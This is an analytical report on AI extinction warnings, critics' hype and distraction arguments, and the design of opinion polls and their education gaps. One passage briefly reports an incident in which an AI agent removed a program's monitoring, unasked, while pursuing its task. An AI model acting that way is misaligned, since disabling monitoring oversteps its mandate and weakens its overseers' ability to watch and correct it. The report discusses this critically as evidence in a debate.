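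Critics also suspect companies of using warnings to shape regulation. According to Nature, however, the warnings weaken the case for rules, while Huang says the companies want relief from existing laws.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to Nature's editorial, which had compared the scientists' concerns to a magician's "sleight of hand". He recommends ignoring attacks on people's character and motives unless they affect how credible the advice is. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had argued for hours that the launch was too dangerous. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 launches, while engineers there put the risk at about one in 100. In that case, the people with a schedule to keep played down the danger. Price concedes that AI has no equivalent of engineers who designed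 the failing part and could predict exactly how it would fail.

### Do the warnings exaggerate what AI can do?

Vinsel originally asked whether a technology does what its sellers claim. Jones wrote that there was no evidence for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as in the intelligence explosion Good described. The warnings of Coxon and Hubinger depend heavily on recursive self-improvement.

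Jones is right to ask for evidence. But a useful warning has to come before the process has run its course, so the relevant evidence is whether AI is already speeding up the work of the people who build it, and by how much. The companies hold the data that would show this. Vinsel's complaint applies to their own accounts of the data, so someone with nothing to sell would have to examine it.

Some evidence of what current models can do comes from outside the companies that sell them. According to Veiga, Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. A sceptic could take that report as a boast. It is harder to say the same of the UK AI Security Institute's July test, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, because the institute is a government body with no model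 to sell. Neither case shows that models are as good at other kinds of work as they are at hacking. Extinction warnings are also mostly about systems that don't exist yet, so how fast models are improving matters more than what they can do today.

Seymour's objection in Jacobin, which doesn't depend on any measurement, is that a language model is a fixed function with no more goals of its own than a thermostat. Researchers may find it useful to describe a model as if it had goals, but he thinks they then mistake this description for a real cause that can generate further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. In his view, the hype lies in this mistake.

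Seymour is right that the word "goal" can mislead. But a thermostat is a strange example for him to use, since its setting does cause the heating to come on, and a faulty one can overheat a house without wanting anything. In the October incident OpenAI reported, an agent removed a program's monitoring as a step towards making the program match a reference version. Whether or not the agent had a goal in any rich sense, its task led it to take a further action that nobody had asked for. Seymour would need to show that this can't happen with more dangerous steps, and the absence of an inner life doesn't show that.

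Marcus makes a different and stronger argument. He expects machines to become superintelligent eventually, but he doubts that this would lead to the death of every human, and he says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction deal with that step in a sophisticated way. A reader could expect AI to improve very quickly and still agree with him. This disagreement is about what superintelligence would lead to, so evidence about marketing would not resolve it.

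Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. For a rough standard he uses commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Hubinger's 10 percent is a million times higher. Even if the true figure were a thousand times smaller than Hubinger's, it would be one in 10,000, still a thousand times the aviation rate. The comparison is crude, as Price says of his own benchmark, and a decade of AI development is not much like a flight. It also doesn't show whether Hubinger's number has any basis. Price's principle justifies investigating a warning even when its author might gain from it, but it doesn't replace the investigation.

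### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Lennard (2026) gives the political version of this premise in an Intercept article, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She argues that the choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and the use of AI in war while technology executives get rich. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks AI companies' damage to the environment is the greater threat. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that overshadow urgent ones. Zuboff, Vinsel's first example of a critic who inflates hype, now argues, according to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), that the prospect of a superintelligent takeover diverts attention from the concentration of economic and computing power.

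The premise is partly empirical, and the Zurich experiments tested it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

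One group of participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants rated how capable AI is of causing various harms, how likely those harms are within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. Not every experiment included every question.

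If the distraction premise is right, people who had just read about catastrophe should rate the immediate harms lower than the control group. The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read the catastrophic headlines, with P values in brackets. Hoes and Gilardi corrected these values for testing many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

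| What people rated | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
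| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

As intended, the headlines made people somewhat more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Concern about immediate harms mostly rose slightly too, or didn't change by more than chance would explain. The exception was in the second experiment, where ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42. The distraction argument predicts such a fall, but the result narrowly misses the conventional threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The correction is sensible because the study had 69 preregistered hypotheses, and about three would pass an uncorrected test by luck even if the headlines had no effect. The larger third experiment, which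 was partly an attempt to repeat the other two, found a small change in the opposite direction. The paper's title is therefore a bit stronger than its results, which don't show consistent distraction but can't rule out a little of it.

In the third experiment, participants thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read. They thought the two would be about equally serious if they happened. Hoes announced the result on social media by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to the phrase but takes it as a sign that any bias Hoes had ran against the finding, which makes the finding more believable.

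Two features of the study's design limit what it can show. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about another. Critics such as Bareis are concerned with limited resources such as newspaper space, research money and legislators' time, and a rating scale can't measure competition for those. Participants had also read five headlines a few minutes earlier, whereas Lennard is describing the effect of years of coverage. A study of budgets, parliamentary debates or newspaper front pages before and after September 2026 would test her claim more directly. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

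The samples also can't show whether graduates respond differently. Hoes and Gilardi balanced them by ideology and gender, and don't compare participants by education in the article. Graduates might be more likely to recognise the catastrophic headlines as a familiar genre and resist them, or they might remember them better.

Price thinks the competition is unnecessary. Whoever governs AI will have to deal with both kinds of risk, and today's decisions will limit later ones, so he would rather people worked on both together. Brauner and Chan made a similar plea in Time magazine. Neither argument settles how to divide a fixed budget, but some measures serve both purposes. A law requiring companies to report when their agents do something nobody asked for would be useful both to people who fear extinction and to people who worry about the security of hospital records.

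Some of the industry's opponents no longer treat the warnings as its propaganda. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). A month earlier, Jones had told supporters of Pull the Plug not to believe the companies when they say their product could end humanity, but Public Citizen's lawyers are quoting such statements to a judge as evidence.

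## Choosing a question that measures belief in extinction

Recent polls put the share of Americans who take extinction from AI seriously between 16 and 73 percent. In October 2025, 53 percent told the online polling company YouGov that AI was likely to destroy humanity (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). Ten weeks earlier, YouGov (2025) had shown people a list of possible causes of extinction, and only 16 percent picked robots or AI as one of the three most likely. In early 2026, YouGov asked about technology in general, and 41 percent were concerned that it would end the human race.

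The newest polls came out in September 2026, after Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings. In a Public First poll for the news site Politico, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gave the breakdown of answers, and *63 فیصد امریکی سمجھتے ہیں کہ اے آئی انسانیت کے ختم کرسکتی ہے* (2026), from Pakistan's Express News, gave the sample size. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the highest figure, 73 percent.

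In the table, words in quotation marks come from the pollsters and the rest is paraphrase.

| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First for Politico, as Sputnik reported | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How large is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain to happen, 46% large or moderate, 15% small, 7% none |
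| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is it that this prediction will come true "at some point in the future": "AI will destroy humanity"? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | How concerned are you that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth"? | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, as Jain reported | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
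| The Argument, as Jain reported | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Which two issues matter most to you? | 6% named AI |
| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Which of these are "the most likely to cause human extinction"? "Please select up to three." | 16% chose robots or AI |

Opinion may have changed between these polls, so the differences may not all be due to wording. The effect of wording is easiest to see when the same people answer several questions. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023 and estimated that 22 percent of the population thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. It estimated that 9 percent thought so for the next 10 years, and that 4 percent would pick AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

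The Argument's two results also come from the same voters. A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues, so only about 2 percent both called extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two. Most of the 6 percent who ranked AI that highly must therefore have been thinking of something else, perhaps jobs. Jain's headline said that a quarter of voters think AI "could" end humanity, but the voters had said "likely", which is stronger.

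A newspaper could report Public First's poll as 17, 63 or 78 percent, depending on whether it counted only people who thought extinction nearly certain, added those who saw a large or moderate risk, or also included those who saw a small one. Most outlets chose 63. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported these judgments about risk as fear, and *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went further. But a risk can be large even if the event is unlikely. Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure of a little over 10 percent within a decade would probably call that a large risk, since everyone would die, and would still say that extinction within the decade is unlikely. Ruth, the invented pharmacist who puts the chance at 3 percent, would answer "not very likely" to Yahoo/YouGov and might well answer "moderate" to Public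 First.

### YouGov's two polls of April 2023

Pollsters have worried about their wording since the first wave of extinction warnings. In early April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults three questions about AI. The last was how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. But YouGov had first asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and then whether people supported a pause in AI development, quoting an open letter's fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". People on social media and in the press suggested improvements, and within days YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens.

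This time YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the pause question to after the one about extinction. It first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause within 10, 100, 1,000 and a million years, and how concerned people were about that. It then asked how likely AI was to end humanity. The 10 percent who answered "impossible" did not get the follow-up about concern, so nobody had to take the danger for granted. YouGov also listed AI with eight other possible causes, from nuclear weapons to an alien invasion. Again, 46 percent were concerned about AI.

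This is good evidence that the earlier questions had not produced the first result. It is weaker evidence about the effect of any single change, because YouGov made the changes together and some may have cancelled out. Screening out people who thought extinction by AI impossible should have lowered the figure, if it had any effect, while opening with questions about the end of humanity could have raised it. The second poll also had a margin of error of about 3 points, so it could have missed a small effect. Both polls used the word "concerned", so comparing them can't show what people meant by it.

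In the second poll, only 43 percent were concerned about the human race ending at all, fewer than the 46 percent who were concerned about AI ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears that AI will end humanity fears that something will. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more probable than a general one that includes it. The three-point gap for AI could be chance, but the gap was 23 points for both nuclear weapons and world war, since 66 percent were concerned about each.

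Naming a cause probably helps people imagine the event, since "the end of the human race" is abstract and most people can picture a nuclear war. The order of the questions may have contributed too, because people answered the general question before YouGov mentioned any cause, and some may never have thought about the subject. Either way, a pollster who names AI will find more concern about extinction than people would have expressed unprompted.

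Naming AI in a poll question could distort the education gap if it raises one group's answers more than the other's. For example, if people without degrees are slightly more likely to answer "somewhat concerned" about whatever a pollster mentions, the poll would show an education gap even if both groups found extinction warnings equally credible. An equal increase in both groups would inflate the overall level of concern but leave the gap much the same.

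### Likelihood, concern and dates

Rethink Priorities noted that respondents who say they are "concerned" about extinction might mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that the thought makes them anxious. Only the first is a belief about whether the warnings are true. In YouGov's second poll, 62 percent of people thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it. For AI the two figures were almost the same, 44 percent for likelihood and 46 percent for concern. The choice of question could still matter for AI, because the two groups may include different people with different levels of education.

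Quinnipiac's wording makes concern even easier to express. Respondents could be concerned that future systems "could potentially threaten" human survival while thinking this extremely unlikely, and only 11 percent were not concerned at all. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. So the 73 percent may include many people who aren't thinking about loss of control. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. That question is about loss of control, but harming people is much less severe than killing everyone.

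Asking about concern is still useful because people can say how they feel more easily than they can estimate a probability. YouGov has also repeated its question for years, so its results can show change. Concern fell from 46 percent in April 2023 to 36 percent in December 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*). YouGov (2025) then recorded 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a later rise to 61 percent among liberals and little change among conservatives since 2023. Changing the wording partway through would prevent these comparisons.

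People may also hide what they believe, for fear of sounding unhinged if they predict extinction or naive if they don't. Rethink Priorities tried to get around this by asking people to guess how many other Americans thought extinction by AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18 percent and the median 13, while 9 percent rated it that likely themselves. The researchers couldn't tell whether a few believers had kept quiet or people had overestimated how alarmed others are. Such silence would matter for the popular claim because graduates who think their colleagues would laugh at them have a reason to keep quiet that other people may not have.

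A question about the likelihood of extinction needs a time limit. Yahoo/YouGov asked about extinction "at some point in the future", so its 53 percent would include someone who expects AI to end humanity in 5,000 years, even though that person has little reason to find the current warnings urgent. In YouGov's second poll, 18 percent thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end from any cause within a decade, and 51 percent thought so within a millennium.

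The date should not be too close either. The warnings of September 2026 were about the next few years, which is an argument for asking about 10 years, but few people may call extinction likely that soon, and a small percentage makes an education gap harder to find. In a poll with 400 graduates, 600 people without degrees and a design effect like the one in AIPI's poll, if 9 percent of the whole sample call extinction likely, the gap has to be about 5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That could be 6 percent of graduates against 11 percent of the others, which is nearly double. If 22 percent of the sample call it likely, the gap has to be about 7 points, for example 18 percent against 25, which is a much smaller difference in proportion. The 9 and 22 percent are Rethink Priorities' 2023 figures for 10 and 50 years, so a pollster would need to check them in a small pilot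 first.

### Lists and people who aren't sure

A single question about AI can't separate people who find extinction warnings credible from people who are gloomy about everything. In YouGov's second poll, one in 10 respondents were concerned about all nine causes of extinction, including an alien invasion. If the poll had asked only about AI, these respondents would have looked like people convinced by Hinton or Bengio.

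Other answers in the Yahoo/YouGov survey suggest that some respondents called predictions likely rather freely. While 61 percent thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, 63 percent thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that people can't control it. At least 24 percent must have called both predictions likely, though it is difficult to see how both could come true. Just before, YouGov had asked what effect AI would have on humanity, and 47 percent said mostly negative. Since 53 percent then called the destruction of humanity likely, at least 6 percent of the sample did so without having called AI's effect mostly negative.

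Some respondents may have been unsure. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer to the question about AI's effect on humanity, and 13 percent chose it, but the question about the predictions had no such option. If 13 percent of those who answered "likely" and 13 percent of those who answered "unlikely" had chosen "not sure" there too, the share answering "likely" would have fallen from 53 percent to about 46, too low to support the claim that most Americans expect AI to destroy humanity.

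Asking people to choose from a list of threats makes it harder for them to agree with everything, but it measures how they rank the threats. Someone who gives AI a 20 percent chance of causing extinction, but ranks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic higher, would not be among YouGov's 16 percent. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible could be, if they picked AI as the least far-fetched option. The result may also depend on how many threats people can pick. Rethink Priorities allowed only one, and 4 percent chose AI, though that poll was two years earlier and used a different list.

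The contents of a list can also influence answers. YouGov's label was "Robots / artificial intelligence", and the same list offered a zombie apocalypse, which 3 percent chose. A respondent inclined to see AI extinction as science fiction could easily take the robots for another film plot. YouGov's 2023 method was better in this respect, since people rated each cause separately on the same scale. The pollster then learns both how likely people think extinction by AI is and how it compares with other dangers, though the questionnaire is longer.

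Offering "not sure" has a drawback too, because people who lean one way can use it to avoid thinking. But many really don't know. About 15 percent gave Public First no opinion on the size of the risk, and 10 percent chose "don't know" from YouGov's list of causes. The YouGov share varied with income, from 14 percent among families earning less than $50,000 to 6 percent among those earning at least $100,000. Income and education are related, so a similar pattern by education is quite possible. Forcing everyone to choose could have moved YouGov's lower-income results by up to 14 points and the higher-income ones by only 6. The safest practice is to offer the option and publish the share who took it in each group, without recalculating the other percentages to exclude those people.

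### A recommended pair

The first question should be "How likely do you think it is that AI will cause the death of all humans within the next 50 years?", with the answers "not at all likely", "slightly likely", "moderately likely", "very likely" and "not sure". "The death of all humans" is better than "destroy humanity" or "threaten human survival", which respondents could take to mean the collapse of society. Asking about likelihood avoids counting people as believers merely because they are worried or think even a small risk of extinction is too large.

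The second question should ask the same thing about nuclear war, to avoid mistaking general pessimism for belief in warnings about AI. Hardly anybody thinks that nuclear weapons exist only in films, or that people who warn about them are trying to sell them. If graduates are less likely than other people to expect extinction from either cause, the gap has little to do with AI, and graduates may just be more optimistic or slower to agree with a pollster. A gap that appears only for AI would be much better evidence for the popular claim, though it still wouldn't show why graduates disbelieve the warnings.

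The pollster should randomly choose which question each person sees first. Half the sample will then answer about AI before seeing any mention of nuclear war, and comparing the two halves will show whether the order mattered. YouGov's second poll of 2023 came close to this pair of questions by having people rate the likelihood of nine possible causes of extinction. But it set no date, and 1,000 respondents are too few to detect an education gap unless it is fairly large.

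## Comparing answers by education

Two recent polls asked Americans how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, but neither pollster has made the answers by education public. The Argument keeps its full crosstabs for paying subscribers, so most of Jain's readers can't see whether graduates answered differently. The free Yahoo/YouGov tables break down responses to the prediction that "AI will destroy humanity" by gender, age, race, party, voter registration, income and 2024 vote, but not by education. YouGov could presumably add that breakdown, since it used education to weight the sample.

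The Quinnipiac University Poll is the best place to look for a direct comparison. Its March 2026 tables have separate columns for adults with and without a four-year degree. The same columns for its September question about threats to human survival would roughly measure any education gap in views on extinction, though the question is loosely worded.

Pollsters have broken down answers to several related questions by education. A few of the questions concern loss of control, which a person can expect without expecting extinction. Others measure general outlook on AI or views on policy, and are much weaker evidence of whether people believe extinction warnings. Nearly all of this evidence is American. Cave and colleagues' British survey compared respondents by social grade, not education.

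### Loss of control in AIPI's poll

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll is the most useful of these because the institute, which favours regulation, published every answer from both groups. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) divides 1,007 likely voters into 320 under "College" and 687 under "No College". The second heading is misleading because it covers everyone without a four-year degree, and 57 percent of them had spent some time at college or held an associate's degree, a two-year qualification.

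AIPI asked both groups whether they agreed with three statements about keeping control of AI.

| Statement | With a degree | Without a degree |
|---|---|---|
| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI as it becomes more powerful, and Congress should ensure that someone addresses it | 86% agree, 7% disagree, 7% not sure | 82% agree, 6% disagree, 11% not sure |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it | 85% agree, 6% disagree, 9% not sure | 81% agree, 8% disagree, 11% not sure |
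| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 87% agree, 6% disagree, 7% not sure | 85% agree, 6% disagree, 9% not sure |

Graduates agreed slightly more often each time, the reverse of what the popular claim predicts. But the gaps are small, and a gap of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. The standard error is about half the margin of error.

The calculation for the statement about losing control takes three steps.

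1. AIPI's poll has a design effect of about 1.85, so the 320 graduates are worth about 173 people in a simple random sample, and the 687 others about 371.
2. The squared standard error of a percentage is p(1 − p)/n, where p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of people. For graduates it is 0.86 × 0.14 / 173, or about 0.0007. For the others it is 0.82 × 0.18 / 371, or about 0.0004.
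3. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of those two numbers, which is about 0.033, or 3.3 points.

The 4-point gap is therefore 1.2 standard errors. If graduates and other voters agreed equally often, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in nearly a quarter of polls, so the gap is no evidence that graduates worry more. With these group sizes and a statement this popular, the gap would have to be about 6.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. AIPI would have needed roughly 2,600 respondents for a 4-point gap to meet the same standard.

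The result still makes it unlikely that graduates generally dismiss the risk of losing control while other people take it seriously. The range within two standard errors of the 4-point gap runs from graduates agreeing about 2.5 points less often than other voters to agreeing about 10.5 points more often. If one group generally dismissed the risk and the other took it seriously, the gap would be far outside that range.

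The design effect used in this calculation describes the whole sample, and it could be larger or smaller within each group. YouGov's method note for the Yahoo/YouGov poll gives the usual approximation, which is 1 plus the square of the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. YouGov's weights had a standard deviation of 0.8 and a mean of 1, so its design effect is 1.64. AIPI's design effect is higher, perhaps partly because AIPI gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

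The formula also assumes a random sample, but the respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the same poll. Graduates who join such panels may differ from other graduates.

AIPI's wording is a bigger problem. The statement about losing control combines two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should act, so someone who accepts only one has no suitable answer. AIPI included an opposing argument in many of its policy questions but not in these three statements, and the omission probably raised agreement in both groups. If people without degrees agree more readily with pollsters, the wording would have made the graduates' lead look smaller than it is.

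More than 80 percent of each group agreed with every statement, which also left little room for a difference between them. The groups might differ more on a harder question, such as whether people will lose control of AI within 20 years.

Disagreement hardly differed between the groups. On the risk of losing control, 7 percent of graduates and 6 percent of people without degrees disagreed, and most of the gap in agreement comes from people who weren't sure. AIPI asked 25 questions about AI, and people without degrees chose "not sure" more often than graduates did on all of them. The same people answered every question, so the 25 results aren't independent. Still, a pollster who publishes only the share of each group that believes something will tend to make people without degrees look more sceptical, when some of them have no opinion.

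### A ban or guardrails

AIPI's poll does show a large education gap in the direction the popular claim suggests. One question asked people to choose between two policies. The first was a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than today's, until researchers had shown that they would be safe. The second, "regulatory guardrails", would require companies to build safety measures into their most advanced models. Among graduates, 13 percent chose the ban, compared with 25 percent of people without degrees.

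The 12-point gap has a standard error of 3.4 points, so it is 3.5 standard errors wide. If the two groups had the same preference, chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one poll in 2,000. Someone who searches 25 questions should expect to find about one gap of two standard errors by chance, but a gap of 3.5 would still be surprising. The design effect would have to be about 6 for chance to be a reasonable explanation.

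But when AIPI asked people to choose between the ban and no regulation, the gap disappeared, with 63 percent of both groups choosing the ban. AIPI interprets this support as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The results by education fit that interpretation for most voters, since even people without degrees preferred guardrails to the ban by 60 percent to 25.

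The table gives the gaps for seven of AIPI's policy questions. A plus sign means that graduates chose the policy more often.

| Policy chosen or supported | With a degree | Without a degree | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on more powerful AI, rather than guardrails | 13% | 25% | −12 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ban on more powerful AI, rather than no regulation | 63% | 63% | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |
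| Guardrails, rather than no regulation | 83% | 74% | +9 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Compulsory safety tests before release | 80% | 66% | +14 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | 64% | 49% | +15 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| A law to make the federal AI testing office permanent | 73% | 58% | +15 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| No new local data centres, rather than data centres with guardrails | 35% | 40% | −5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

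A journalist could use the row on the ban and guardrails to report that people without degrees take the danger more seriously, or the row on safety tests to report that graduates do. The evidence for the two gaps is about equally strong, and neither gap measures belief in the extinction risk.

A preference for guardrails is hard to treat as dismissal of extinction warnings, because AIPI told voters that the guardrails were meant to address "extreme risks", such as AI that helps someone make biological weapons or AI that evades human control. The 76 percent of graduates who preferred guardrails to a ban therefore chose a policy aimed partly at loss of control.

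A more likely explanation is that graduates have more faith in regulators. Guardrails work only if officials write sensible rules and companies obey them, whereas a ban requires less expertise from everybody. When AIPI asked whether the government or the companies should lead on safety standards, 68 percent of graduates and 58 percent of people without degrees chose the government. Twenty-one percent of people without degrees opposed the federal testing office, compared with 10 percent of graduates, so uncertainty doesn't fully explain this gap. AIPI didn't ask people how much they trust regulators, so the explanation remains a guess.

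Answers about data centres also count against the idea that people without degrees simply like bans. Given a choice between guardrails and keeping new data centres out of their community, people without degrees were only 5 points more likely than graduates to want to keep them out, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Graduates chose oversight more often than non-graduates on all eight questions that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) groups together as tests of support for federal oversight, by 4 to 14 points. AIPI doesn't mention this in its report, which breaks down the results by party, age and gender. Its preference for regulation may have influenced its questions, but the wording would have to affect one group more than the other to distort the education gap. Long questions full of technical terms could do that, but AIPI worded the poll fairly plainly and kept terms such as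 "hardware attestation" for its report.

### Giving AI power

*41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) reports a poll of 1,496 likely voters under 40 by the American polling company Rasmussen Reports and the campaign website StoppingSocialism.com. One question proposed taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI system control the majority of public policy. Another proposed putting an AI system in charge of the world's largest militaries so that fewer people would die in wars.

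| Highest education | Respondents | Support AI control of public policy | Support AI control of militaries | Strongly oppose AI control of militaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high-school diploma | 86 | 70% | 56% | 15% |
| High-school diploma | 462 | 48% | 37% | 30% |
| Some college | 325 | 37% | 28% | 45% |
| College degree | 442 | 34% | 34% | 48% |
| Graduate degree | 173 | 34% | 35% | 50% |

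If people with less schooling found warnings about loss of control more credible, they should be more reluctant to put AI in charge of armies. In these answers they were less reluctant, and the difference is clearest in the column for strong opposition. This evidence is indirect, though. Rasmussen introduced the question on public policy by saying that many Americans are unhappy with government, so some respondents may have been expressing dislike of politicians rather than support for AI. The questions also told people to suppose that AI continues to improve, and someone who fears today's AI companies might still trust a much better AI.

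The figures for people without a high-school diploma may be unreliable. The survey included only 86 of them, fewer than the 100 that AAPOR recommends as a minimum, and their support is suspiciously high. Half strongly supported AI control of public policy, and 40 percent strongly supported AI control of militaries. For both questions, "strongly support" came first in the table of answers. If it also came first on the screen, some of these people may have been clicking through the survey without reading it. The pattern remains without this group, because people with only a high-school diploma were 14 points more likely than college graduates to support AI control of public policy.

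Education is also harder to interpret than usual in this sample because 359 of the 1,496 respondents were still attending college or university. Some people in the "some college" row will have degrees within a few years.

Respondents with some college but no degree answered more like graduates than like people who had stopped at high school. Among them, 37 percent supported AI control of public policy, compared with 34 percent of college graduates and 48 percent of people with a high-school diploma. Tables like AIPI's, which divide voters only by whether they have a four-year degree, would miss this difference. The popular claim is about college-educated people, so a pollster testing it should ideally report at least three education groups separately.

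### General outlook on AI

Polls on general feelings about AI seem to contradict each other on the effect of education. The Greek Courier (2026) reported on an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from late February and early March. Micah Roberts, a Republican pollster, said the results showed how "negativity toward AI drops as people become higher-educated". In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults around the same time, 86 percent of those with a four-year degree were very or somewhat concerned about AI, compared with 77 percent of those without one.

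Quinnipiac's graduates were also more excited about AI, with about 43 percent very or somewhat excited, compared with 31 percent of the others. Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately, so respondents could express both, and many graduates evidently did. If a little over a third of respondents had degrees, as the overall percentages imply, both gaps are more than three standard errors. Roberts could therefore be right that graduates are less negative overall, even though more of them are concerned.

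The AI Policy Institute put excitement and concern at opposite ends of one scale, so people who felt both had to choose. Graduates answered much like people without degrees. Among graduates, 57 percent leaned towards concern and 22 percent towards excitement, compared with 55 and 16 percent of those without degrees. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

In both polls, graduates chose moderate answers more often than people without degrees. On AIPI's scale, 46 percent of graduates chose "somewhat excited" or "somewhat concerned", compared with 29 percent of non-graduates. Non-graduates were more likely to choose the strongest level of concern, at 36 percent compared with 30 percent of graduates, though that gap is only 1.4 standard errors. In Quinnipiac's poll, 58 percent of graduates trusted information from AI "some of the time", compared with 44 percent of other adults, who were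 more likely to trust it hardly ever.

The gap between graduates and others can depend on which answers a pollster adds together. In Quinnipiac's poll, 39 percent of graduates and 38 percent of the others were "very concerned". A 9-point gap appears only after adding the people who were "somewhat concerned". A question about extinction could have the same problem. If graduates tend to avoid "very likely", a headline that counts only that answer would make them seem more dismissive of the danger than they are. Pollsters should publish every answer by education so that readers can combine the answers themselves.

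Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives more detail on concern, from a spring 2025 poll of 1,067 likely voters conducted with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. Concern was 65 percent among people with a high-school diploma, 75 percent among those with some college, 76 percent among college graduates and 74 percent among people with graduate degrees. Again the difference is between high-school graduates and people with more education, with no sign that concern falls among the most educated. The 11-point gap between high-school and college graduates is about 2.8 standard errors before allowing for weighting, and about 2 if weighting reduced Rasmussen's precision as much as it reduced AIPI's. The gap may be real, but another poll is needed to confirm it.

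Rasmussen also asked whether people would use AI more to empower individuals or to control them over the next decade. People with graduate degrees were the least likely to say control, at 35 percent, compared with 42 percent of college graduates and 48 percent of people with some college. The question concerns what governments and businesses might do to people with AI, not whether humans could lose control of it. A voter who fears surveillance could answer "control them" and still think the machines will always obey.

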